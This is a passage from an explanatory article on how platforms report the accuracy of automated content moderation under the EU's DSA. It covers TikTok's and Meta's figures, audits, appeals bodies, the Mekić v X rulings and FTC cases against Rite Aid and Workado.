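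| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about three quarters |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 60% |

The calculation works because the three measures are linked. Suppose a company counted a set of items of which a share $\pi$ broke the rules. With recall $r$ and precision $P$, the missed violations make up a share $\pi(1-r)$ of the set, and the wrong removals a share $\pi r(1-P)/P$. Together these are all the errors, so if $A$ is the accuracy,

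$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{(1-r)+r(1-P)/P}$$

On Facebook and Instagram, the share of violations among the counted items is low, as one would expect if Meta had counted ordinary posts, since few of those break the rules. With so few violations, Facebook's software could miss almost half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. At Pinterest and X, about three quarters of the counted items must have been violations, so those companies probably counted content that was already under suspicion. High recall is much easier to get on such a set, because it leaves out the violations that nobody suspected. The recall figures, 52% for Facebook and 98.7% for X, therefore don't show which classifier is better.

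Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of items. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 90%, even if the company counted no allowed posts that it had correctly left up. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the February original on April 1.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is the strangest number in the table. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. If only a tenth of these were automated removals, a recall of 0.15% would mean users had posted about 1.7 billion violating items in six months. More likely, YouTube was counting something much narrower than the heading suggests. It filed ranges instead of single values in this part of the template, so its figures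 in the table are presumably averages. Its accuracy of 98.9% is about what a program that removed nothing would score on the same items.

Meta reports higher precision for the EU than worldwide. For the third quarter of 2025, its global figures were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its EU filing, for a period that includes that quarter, gave 96% and 97%. Both pairs may be right, because the EU template covers only automated removals, while Meta's global samples cover content it acted on by any method. But depending on whether they saw the EU or the global figure, readers might think that about one Instagram removal in 33 was wrong, or as many as one in eight.

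### TikTok's 99.2% and 97.6%

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the company's moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. For the second half of the year, Social Media Today reported about 112 million removals and quoted TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". The error rate appears to have tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

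The two figures may not be comparable. TikTok called the first one "accuracy" without defining it, while the second is the precision of automated decisions. TikTok also filed an accuracy figure of 91.8% for the second period, so comparing the two numbers called "accuracy" would show a much steeper drop.

The content changed too. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the later total includes comments for the first time in a DSA report. Comments are short and often make sense only as replies, so software may well misjudge them more often than videos. If 27.8 million of the 112 million removals were of the same kinds as before and still had an error rate of 0.8%, an error rate of about 2.9% for the rest would bring the overall rate to 2.4% with no decline in TikTok's moderation of videos.

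Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this volume. TikTok said its software had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. If that share holds for all 112 million removals, about 105 million were automated, and a 2.4% error rate would mean roughly 2.5 million mistakes in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. This estimate excludes posts that TikTok hid or demoted instead of removing. Trujillo and colleagues count about 259 million actions of all kinds that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its terms.

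TikTok filed a recall of 93.8%, which is also the share of violating content that its software handled without a human reviewer. TikTok most likely calculated this recall by dividing the violations its software removed by all the violations it found, whether through software or people. The filed accuracy of 91.8% supports this. If TikTok didn't count allowed posts that it had left up, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8% would give an accuracy of about 91.7%, which matches the filed figure, allowing for rounding.

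A recall calculated in this way leaves out every violation that nobody found. In the imaginary service, suppose moderators later catch 2,500 of the 12,000 violations that the classifier missed. The service could then report a recall of 38,000 out of 40,500, or 93.8%, although its classifier caught only 76% of all violations. The reported figure would rise if the service dismissed moderators, because those who remained would find fewer of the misses.

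TikTok has been cutting its moderation staff. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) lists 3,738 moderators for the region in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million items in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically. If 2.4% of the automated removals were still wrong, that would be about 2.3 million mistakes.

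### Checking the figures against reversals

The same reports give the number of decisions that a platform reversed after users complained, which is a rough check on precision. In its August 2026 study, the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month and reversed its decision, at least in part, in 46% of cases. That is about 6.9 million reversals in six months, or 2.7% of the actions TikTok took on its own initiative. On Instagram, reversals equal about 6.1% of such actions, compared with the 3% error rate for automated removals implied by a precision of 97%. On Facebook, they equal 1.1%, well below the 4% that its precision implies.

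These comparisons don't prove that TikTok or Instagram reported a false precision figure. Users can also complain about suspended accounts, decisions by human moderators and refusals to act on a report, none of which count towards the precision of automated removals. The Danish figures show that Instagram mostly suspends accounts instead of removing posts, and some people may get an account back by providing new proof of identity, which doesn't mean the software was wrong. But the gap at Instagram is large enough that a regulator could reasonably ask for separate figures on reversals of automated removals.

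Agarwal and colleagues would go further and have companies set targets for precision and recall in advance. At present a company has to disclose how often its software was right, but it doesn't have to promise any level of accuracy, so no result counts as a failure. If it had published a target, enough reversals could show that it had fallen short.

The paper raises the objection that companies would set targets low enough to meet easily. The team suggests requiring them to publish the targets they use internally and explain any change. Companies could also redefine which posts a target covers, so they would have to publish that definition too and keep it fixed. Targets would be of little use for small languages or rare violations, where a company makes too few decisions to measure accuracy precisely.

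### What the Danish study found

A few days after TikTok and the others filed, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that people could now easily compare how much platforms moderate in areas such as scams. The Danish researchers agree that the template is a big improvement on the reports they studied in 2024, but they found empty fields, errors and categories so broad that comparison was often impossible. The eight platforms put about 240 million decisions under some form of "other", including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. Readers would learn very little from a precision figure for such decisions, because they wouldn't know what the software was meant to detect.

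The reports also don't make clear what counts as one piece of content. Some companies may count a comment separately from the post it replies to, while others may not. The reports don't state how much people post in total, so readers can't use them to work out what share of posts a platform removes. Pinterest reported about 35 times as many actions per user as YouTube. That might reflect differences in rules, users or counting methods, but the filings don't show which.

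The Danish study cites an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, after Meta announced that it would require more confidence before removing posts. Such a cut could raise precision by removing fewer allowed posts, but also leave up more violations. Comparing recall before and after the change would show whether Meta missed a larger share of violations, but Meta filed no comparable recall figure from before the change.

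Even the number of decisions is uncertain. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each restriction to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the totals in the platforms' reports. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, LinkedIn reported 4 million and sent 150,000 records, while YouTube reported 30 million on user content and sent about 170,000. The two counts were much closer for Facebook, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business.

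The platforms also describe automation differently in their reports and in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single database record as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X typically acted on the day the content appeared. This labeling affects the accuracy figures because a company has to decide which removals were automatic before it can measure how many of them were right.

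### Languages that the average hides

Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram filed accuracy figures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven, while Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it reported by language and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and a Polish speaker in Ireland counts towards the Irish figure.

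A figure for each language also requires people who can judge posts in that language. The Danish study found that Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. At 30 seconds a post, the Maltese speaker could judge nearly 1,000 posts in a day, enough for a decent estimate of precision. But nobody else on the team could check those judgements, so any misunderstandings would affect the published figure.

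LinkedIn's moderators covered 12 official languages, so it is unclear who judged the posts behind its figures for the other official languages. The company may have used outside contractors, machine translation or a language model. Each would introduce its own errors, and a classifier that relied on the same translation software could make the same mistakes as the people checking it.

The best-known example of an average hiding poor accuracy in one language comes from Facebook. In October 2021, Politico reported that, according to leaked internal documents, the company's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The wording is ambiguous, but the figure is more plausibly the share of the software's Arabic deletions that were wrong, which would be a precision of 23%. If the software had instead deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts,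 most of them would have disappeared from Facebook.

An overall figure can easily hide this. Suppose 1,000 of the imaginary service's 40,000 removals are in Arabic and 770 of those are wrong. If 1,230 of the other 39,000 removals are also wrong, overall precision is still 95%. Excluding Arabic would raise it only to about 97%.

The DSA's breakdown wouldn't reveal it either, because Arabic isn't an official EU language. Turkish, Russian and Ukrainian are also left out, though millions of people in the EU speak them. The language figures omit photographs and videos without words too, because the template's instructions exclude content whose violation has nothing to do with its audio or text.

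### What auditors check

Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions, which is far more than an outside tester gets. They must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with a report on how they will carry out the recommendations.

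The auditors judge whether the company has met its obligations under the DSA. Article 15(1)(e) requires it to publish indicators of accuracy, but the law sets no minimum value for them. A platform whose classifier misses nearly every violation can therefore meet this requirement if it reports that correctly. Other parts of the law require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them, so an auditor could question whether a classifier that misses half of all violations is effective.

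How much an audit reveals about a classifier depends on how the auditor checks the published figure. The simplest check is to confirm that the company filled in the template. A better one is to recalculate the figure from the company's own labelled sample. This would catch arithmetic mistakes and odd definitions, such as a recall that leaves out undiscovered violations, but it would not catch wrong decisions by the company's reviewers.

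The most informative check is to have independent reviewers label a new sample from the logs. If TikTok's precision is 97.6%, for example, they should find about 24 mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen automated removals. Finding 60 would be strong evidence that the published figure was wrong or that the reviewers were applying a different standard. The Commission's 2023 rules for auditors allow them to test algorithmic systems themselves, so this kind of audit is possible under existing law.

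Published results suggest that compliance is improving, at least on paper. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) compared the first two years of audits and found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. The remaining opinions were positive with comments. KPMG adds that the Commission's investigations still limit the overall conclusions.

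These percentages cover all the obligations that auditors examined, so they don't mean that 79% of classifiers passed a test. A positive opinion on transparency reporting could follow from any of the three checks above, and readers need the description of the auditor's procedure to know which. The second-year audits came before the common template, so they couldn't have caught the missing language figures or the impossible combination of numbers in the February 2026 filings.

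### Data for researchers

Researchers can look for the errors that auditors miss, but only if they get suitable data. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, can access data that is already public on a platform. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they belong to a research institution, study risks to society or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

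Public data is enough to look for violations that a platform left up, but it is little help with wrongful removals, because removed posts are no longer public. The eight platforms sent 630 million records to the database of individual restrictions in the second half of 2025, but each record contains only details such as the type of content, the legal basis for the decision and its date. Without the posts, no one can use these records to judge whether any of the decisions was right.

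A vetted researcher could ask for a random sample from the company's logs, as an auditor can, and use it to estimate precision and recall for any language or dialect with enough posts. The request would raise privacy problems because some removed posts contain intimate images or someone's address.

Researchers have had difficulty getting access even to public data. According to the American Society of International Law, the Commission announced preliminary findings in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had breached the DSA, partly by failing to give researchers adequate access to such data. The findings don't settle the outcome of the investigation.

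The Commission also runs a channel through which employees can anonymously send it memos, emails and metrics. This could reveal facts that no sample of posts contains, such as the 95% certainty that Meta reportedly required before banning a suspected scammer.

### Error rates under two other laws

Another EU law, Regulation 2021/1232, temporarily allowed email and messaging services to scan private communications for child sexual abuse material, despite the EU's confidentiality rules. Companies that relied on it had to publish yearly reports that included the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. In a 2023 review, the Commission found that the companies had supplied too little comparable data to show whether the scanning was proportionate. An extension adopted in 2024 moved the regulation's expiry date to April 3, 2026.

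Part of the difficulty is that "ratio" can mean several things. Suppose a service scans a billion messages and flags 2,000, of which 400 are innocent. The false positives are 0.00004% of all messages but 20% of those flagged. The first figure helps estimate the risk to an average user, and the second helps the police judge how far to trust a report. Because the law required figures only for false positives, neither would show how much abuse material the software had missed.

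Under the Online Safety Act, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, must consider how accurate, effective and free from bias a technology is before recommending that services use it to search for harmful content. In June 2025 it proposed that services evaluate such tools with suitable measures and set them to balance precision and recall appropriately, but it proposed no fixed minimum for either.

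That makes accuracy a condition for using the software, whereas the DSA requires companies to report it afterwards. Ofcom's approach could stop a poor classifier before it removes anything, but each service would still largely decide for itself what balance is appropriate. A service that tested its tool only on suspicious posts could also get an inflated recall figure, as some of the platforms that filed in the EU did.

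## Who answers for a wrong decision

An error rate describes a system's decisions overall, so a suspended user can't use it to determine whether her own suspension was a mistake. If 97% of a platform's suspensions are correct, she can infer only that about three in 100 are mistakes. Hers may be more likely than that to be wrong, because the percentage of correct suspensions could be much lower for her language or for the rule she supposedly broke.

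Courts face a similar problem. In 1977 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The probability that any one spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, which in theory meets the standard of proof in a civil case. Most people still think it would be unjust to make him pay on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A precision of 97% is much stronger evidence than Cohen's 50.1%, but it also describes a group and not the individual case.

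An error rate can even count against a user who appeals. Suppose 3% of suspensions are wrong, and human reviewers judge cases correctly 90% of the time. If a reviewer concludes that her suspension was a mistake, the chance that it really was one is

$$\frac{0.03\times 0.9}{0.03\times 0.9+0.97\times 0.1}\approx 0.22$$

A service that wanted only to minimize mistakes would therefore overrule the reviewer and reject every appeal. This calculation assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone suspended. If 15% of the suspensions under appeal were wrong, the chance that hers was wrong would be 61%, and the service should believe the reviewer. Either way, the outcome of her appeal would depend partly on how other people behaved.

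### What EU law gives the user

EU law gives users rights that don't depend on how accurate the platform is overall. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of what the user published must send a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service must describe the facts behind the decision, say whether software detected the content or made the decision, name the law or rule the content broke and explain why, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It doesn't have to explain how a classifier arrived at its score, and the reasons it gives may not be those that produced the decision.

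The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars the platform from taking those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". That wording seems to allow software to sort the complaints and draft the answers, so it doesn't guarantee that a person will study each complaint from scratch.

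If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Users can also go to court.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, separately restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies and users disagreed for years about what this phrase requires.

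### What an explanation must contain

The leading ruling on the phrase concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and an Austrian court found that it had not told her enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, then ruled on what she was entitled to be told. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling.

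The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Full disclosure is not required either. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* quotes the judges' statement that companies need not give a complex explanation of the algorithm. The judges suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

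A company can produce that kind of explanation with only black-box access, by editing the input and running the classifier again. The result is true of the classifier by construction, unlike many other explanations. But several changes may each reverse a decision, and the company chooses which to mention. If removing either a slur or the name of a minority would have kept a post up, the company would presumably rather mention the slur.

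The word "actually" makes the ruling stricter than some philosophers would be. Babic and colleagues think a good justification for a decision can be enough, however the machine reached it. A company that followed their advice and wrote a sound justification afterwards would not have described the procedure it actually applied.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations of automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

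### Mekić v X

On October 11, 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, posted there about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. He wrote that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals, and linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation. It hid his account from search suggestions, his posts from search results, and both from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

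X didn't tell him about the restriction. He learned of it from other users who couldn't find him. X lifted it on October 16, after a further review showed that it was unjustified, and didn't tell him that either. He learned which post had caused it from a letter in January 2024. By then he had brought two cases in Amsterdam, representing himself in both.

In the small-claims case, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on July 5 that X had broken its contract with the user, since he paid for a premium account. It rejected X's defence that its terms allowed it to withdraw services at any time for any reason, because such a term is unfair to consumers. It ordered X to pay him $1.87, about six days of his subscription, and to give him a proper point of contact. X also argued that it had too many posts on its service to be expected to send such explanations. The judge replied that X had offered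 no evidence for this and that the DSA imposes greater obligations on large platforms.

The judge found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the breach. The $1.87 in damages was for breach of contract. Some summaries overstate the DSA's role in the outcome. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court declared a violation of Article 17. In *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) calls the $1.87 the first damages award under the DSA, as far as he knows.

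The data-protection case, which the same court decided a day earlier (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), had more to do with the software. X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision because people had set the system's parameters. The judge disagreed because nobody at X had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. If X's argument had succeeded, hardly any decision would count as automated, since people set the threshold of every classifier.

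The judge also found that the restriction significantly affected Mekić. He used the account professionally, and a suspicion of child abuse could have had serious consequences if X had passed it on, although there was no evidence that it had. X should have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. It now had to give him information that would help him contest the decision, such as the factors the system had taken into account, along with any reputation scores and labels attached to his account. He was also entitled to see his entries in Guano, X's internal log of actions taken on accounts. He had no right to the algorithm, but he hadn't asked for it. The court set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

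X told the small-claims judge that no appeal was possible in that procedure, but it appealed in the data-protection case. It had released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), Mekić had received only about 10% of his data. On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly in his favour. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's objections to each part separately. For most parts, X could name only a general risk that people would get around its systems. But the judges let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because the times could show bot operators how quickly X's defences react.

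That is a sensible way to deal with secrecy, but few users could use it. A five-day restriction led to two and a half years of litigation, and Mekić is unusually well qualified to conduct it. The Dutch consumer and market authority had also turned down his request to take action against X. When members of parliament asked about this, van Bruggen (2026) replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the authority may take into account that a civil case is already under way. The state secretary also thought that the appeal ruling applied existing law and didn't reinterpret it.

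His restriction was also relatively easy to detect. Leerssen points out that anyone can search for an account and see whether it appears, but a user whose posts rank lower in other people's feeds may never be able to prove it. Leerssen also cites a Belgian case involving a larger sum, in which Meta had to pay a member of the European Parliament more than €27,000 for wrongly restricting his visibility without telling him.

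### Disputes before an outside body

Most people will find an outside dispute body more practical than a court. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the largest source of published figures on such bodies used here, covers more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026. Users pay nothing. The centre's staff judge the output by deciding whether the platform followed its own rules, so they need to see the post but don't need to know anything about the classifier.

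About 12,400 disputes were eligible. The table shows what happened to the main kinds.

| Decision in dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Share of those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

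The Appeals Centre overturned 1,006 of 1,433 platform decisions (70%) to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. Euronews (2026) reported this as evidence that platforms were systematically failing to enforce their rules. Users have grounds for complaint, since about a thousand posts that broke the rules stayed up, but the 70% figure doesn't show how often platforms make this mistake, because the cases are not a random sample of their decisions.

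Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, sent in more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up. Such groups pick posts that they think break the rules, so the overturn rate depends largely on how well they choose. The rate was 84% for the Slovak group's cases and 64% for the Polish group's. This also affects comparisons between platforms. The Appeals Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 58% of YouTube's, but if one group is better at choosing cases and reports mainly TikTok videos, TikTok will look worse.

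The suspension figures have a different problem, a lack of evidence. People sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Many fell outside the body's remit, leaving about 5,000 eligible ones. Platforms supplied the relevant content for fewer than 150 of these, or under 3%. An error rate of 35% in 150 suspensions would mean about 52 mistakes. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the other 4,850 were right. The share of wrong suspensions among the eligible disputes could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. The platforms also chose which cases to document, and may have found it easier to document the ones they were sure of.

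When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of all its decisions. Nobody has examined the case in a default decision, and the platform can ignore the result, so counting these decisions as wins, which would give users a success rate of 88%, overstates their success. The Appeals Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

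When evidence is missing, some platforms say they can't find the content, and others send only the text of the user's profile. Sometimes they argue that a suspension for repeatedly sharing suspect material falls outside Article 21, which the Appeals Centre disputes. Some of the difficulty may be real, because the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and an account suspended for suspicious behaviour may have no such post. But if a platform can't show an outsider what a user did wrong, it probably hasn't told the user either.

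The process can work when the platform supplies the evidence. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and the user complained to the Appeals Centre in March 2025. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the reviewers found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok carried out their decision. Platforms appear to do this uncommonly for posts they have left up. Of more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases, the Appeals Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have acted on.

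### The vendor and the deployer

X ran its own filter and imposed the restriction itself, so Mekić at least knew whom to sue. When a service buys its classifier from a vendor, each company knows only part of how a decision was made. The vendor knows the training data, the labelling instructions and the test results. The service knows its users, sets the threshold and chooses the penalty, so it can turn the same score into a warning label or a permanent ban. If the decision is wrong, each company can blame the part that the other controls.

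Suppose a vendor advises its customers to act only on scores of 0.9 or more, and says that 95% of flags at those scores are correct. A forum suspends every account that scores 0.7 or more. Reviewers check 1,000 suspensions and find 230 wrong. The forum blames the vendor's scores for the errors, but the vendor says the forum set its threshold too low.

The forum could settle this by checking its logs. If 600 of the accounts scored at least 0.9 and 30 of those suspensions were wrong, the vendor's 95% figure is accurate for those accounts, and the other 200 mistakes came from the forum's lower threshold. If 180 of the 600 were wrong, the vendor's figure doesn't hold on this forum, but the model may still not be defective. Precision falls where fewer people break the rules, so the vendor's responsibility depends largely on whether it said what kind of posts it had tested. The suspended user can't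 do this analysis because she sees only the suspension, and she may never learn that a vendor was involved.

The law on credit scores has begun to close this gap. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise the agency could say it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked. In the Austrian case, too, Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer an explanation, although it was the phone company that had turned her down.

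A moderation vendor whose scores largely decide who gets suspended might fall under the same reasoning. The parallel isn't exact, since a credit agency knows whom it is scoring, while a moderation vendor may receive posts without names. These rulings settle who must explain a decision, but not who is liable for a wrong one. The deployer can't pass its own duties to the vendor, because Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA apply to the service that took the action, whoever wrote the software.

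### Liability without opening the model

Two American cases, one against a deployer and one against a vendor, show how much a regulator can do without knowing how a classifier works. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. From 2012 to 2020, software in hundreds of stores compared shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. Employees followed the matched shoppers, searched them, asked them to leave or called the police. According to the complaint, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

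The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked its vendors whether they had. One vendor expressly declined in its contract to guarantee accuracy. Rite Aid also did not track false matches afterwards, so nobody could calculate an error rate. In one five-day period, the software sent more than 900 alerts about a single person from over 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. The FTC could still show without reference labels that most of these alerts must have been wrong, because nobody could have visited all those stores in five days.

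Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had used the technology only in a pilot at a limited number of stores. It settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. The vendor's disclaimer did not protect Rite Aid and arguably made its position worse, because the disclaimer gave the company a reason to run its own tests.

The second case began in April 2025 and concerned Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance, and that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Under the final order, Workado may not make claims about the accuracy of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence.

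The agency didn't have to show how either product reached its answers, or prove that anyone had intended harm. The Rite Aid case required more than outputs, since the charge that the company had never tested the software rested on its contracts and records. The Workado case rested almost entirely on a comparison between advertised and measured accuracy. A vendor that sells a moderation classifier in the United States by advertising an accuracy figure runs the same risk if the figure applies only to the vendor's own test data. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court has ruled on the agency's reasoning.

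These cases also did little for the people the software misjudged. The FTC acted for consumers in general, and Workado's customers were the people who bought the detector, not the writers whose work it wrongly flagged as AI-generated. A regulator can stop a bad system because of its error rate, but someone contesting a single decision still needs a person to review it.

### How sure a service should be

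A group of academics and civil-society organisations, including the EFF, published the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation in 2018 and revised them in 2021. The revised version says companies should use software to remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. It also asks them to let users appeal to a person who wasn't involved in the original decision.

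The principles don't say how high is sufficient, and no single number would suit every case. If a service is sure with probability $p$ that an account breaks the rules, and a wrongful suspension does harm $c$ while leaving a real offender alone does harm $h$, then suspending does less harm on average when

$$(1-p)\,c<p\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

If the two harms are equal, the service need only be more than 50% sure. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad, it should be at least 90% sure. A company's threshold can also show roughly how it weighs the two harms. Meta reportedly banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. If a ban had been its only option, that would imply that Meta considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on. It had other options, such as charging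 suspects more, so the ratio is only a rough indication, but the threshold still reflects a judgement about harm that the company can be asked to defend.

A mistaken suspension that a person corrects within an hour harms the user far less than one that lasts for months, so a service with fast appeals can justify a lower threshold. X could have defended hiding Mekić's post briefly while somebody checked it. The judge in the data-protection case took a similar view, faulting X for its silence but not for restricting the account while it investigated.

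Platforms reply that careful review is impossible at their scale. Whether this is true depends on what they would have to review. TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month in the EU in the second half of 2025. If a person spent two minutes on each, the work would take roughly 550 full-time staff, and at ten minutes each it would take about 2,800. TikTok later reported 3,738 moderators for the region, so it could clearly spare 550, but using 2,800 would leave few people for anything else. Leerssen accepts that giving reasons for every decision could become very costly and might help spammers, but he considers this worry mostly theoretical as long as platforms often give users no reasons at all.

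Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues (2017) propose another approach in *Accountable Algorithms*. Companies would prove that they followed a fixed procedure, which would give users some assurance without revealing anything secret. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a computer system to account. Code may be unreadable, and readers can't tell whether the company actually ran it.

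In moderation this could work as follows. Before taking any decisions, the company combines the classifier's weights $w$, its threshold $t$ and a secret random number $k$, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the result:

$$C=H(w,t,k)$$

This hash is a short string from which nobody can work out the weights. It also commits the company to those weights, since it couldn't find others that produce the same string. When the company later removes a post $x$, it gives the user a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing why. Here, the statement is that under the weights and threshold behind $C$, the post's score meets the threshold, or $f_w(x)\ge t$. The user, or a court, can check the proof against the published string without seeing the weights or the threshold.

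Such a proof would have helped in Brazil, where prosecutors suspected Meta of treating two presidential candidates differently. Meta could have used it to show that it applied the same model and threshold to both. The proof would not have shown that the model itself was even-handed, though Kroll and colleagues discuss how companies could design systems to prove further properties of this kind. For a large neural network, producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the score, so a service might offer one only for disputed decisions. The method does not cover decisions by human reviewers.

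The proof also would not show whether the procedure is any good. The judge in Mekić's data-protection case found that X's system selected posts by certain words. Even if X had proved that it treated Mekić's criticism of a child-protection law the same way as every other post with those words, he would still have needed a person to read the post.
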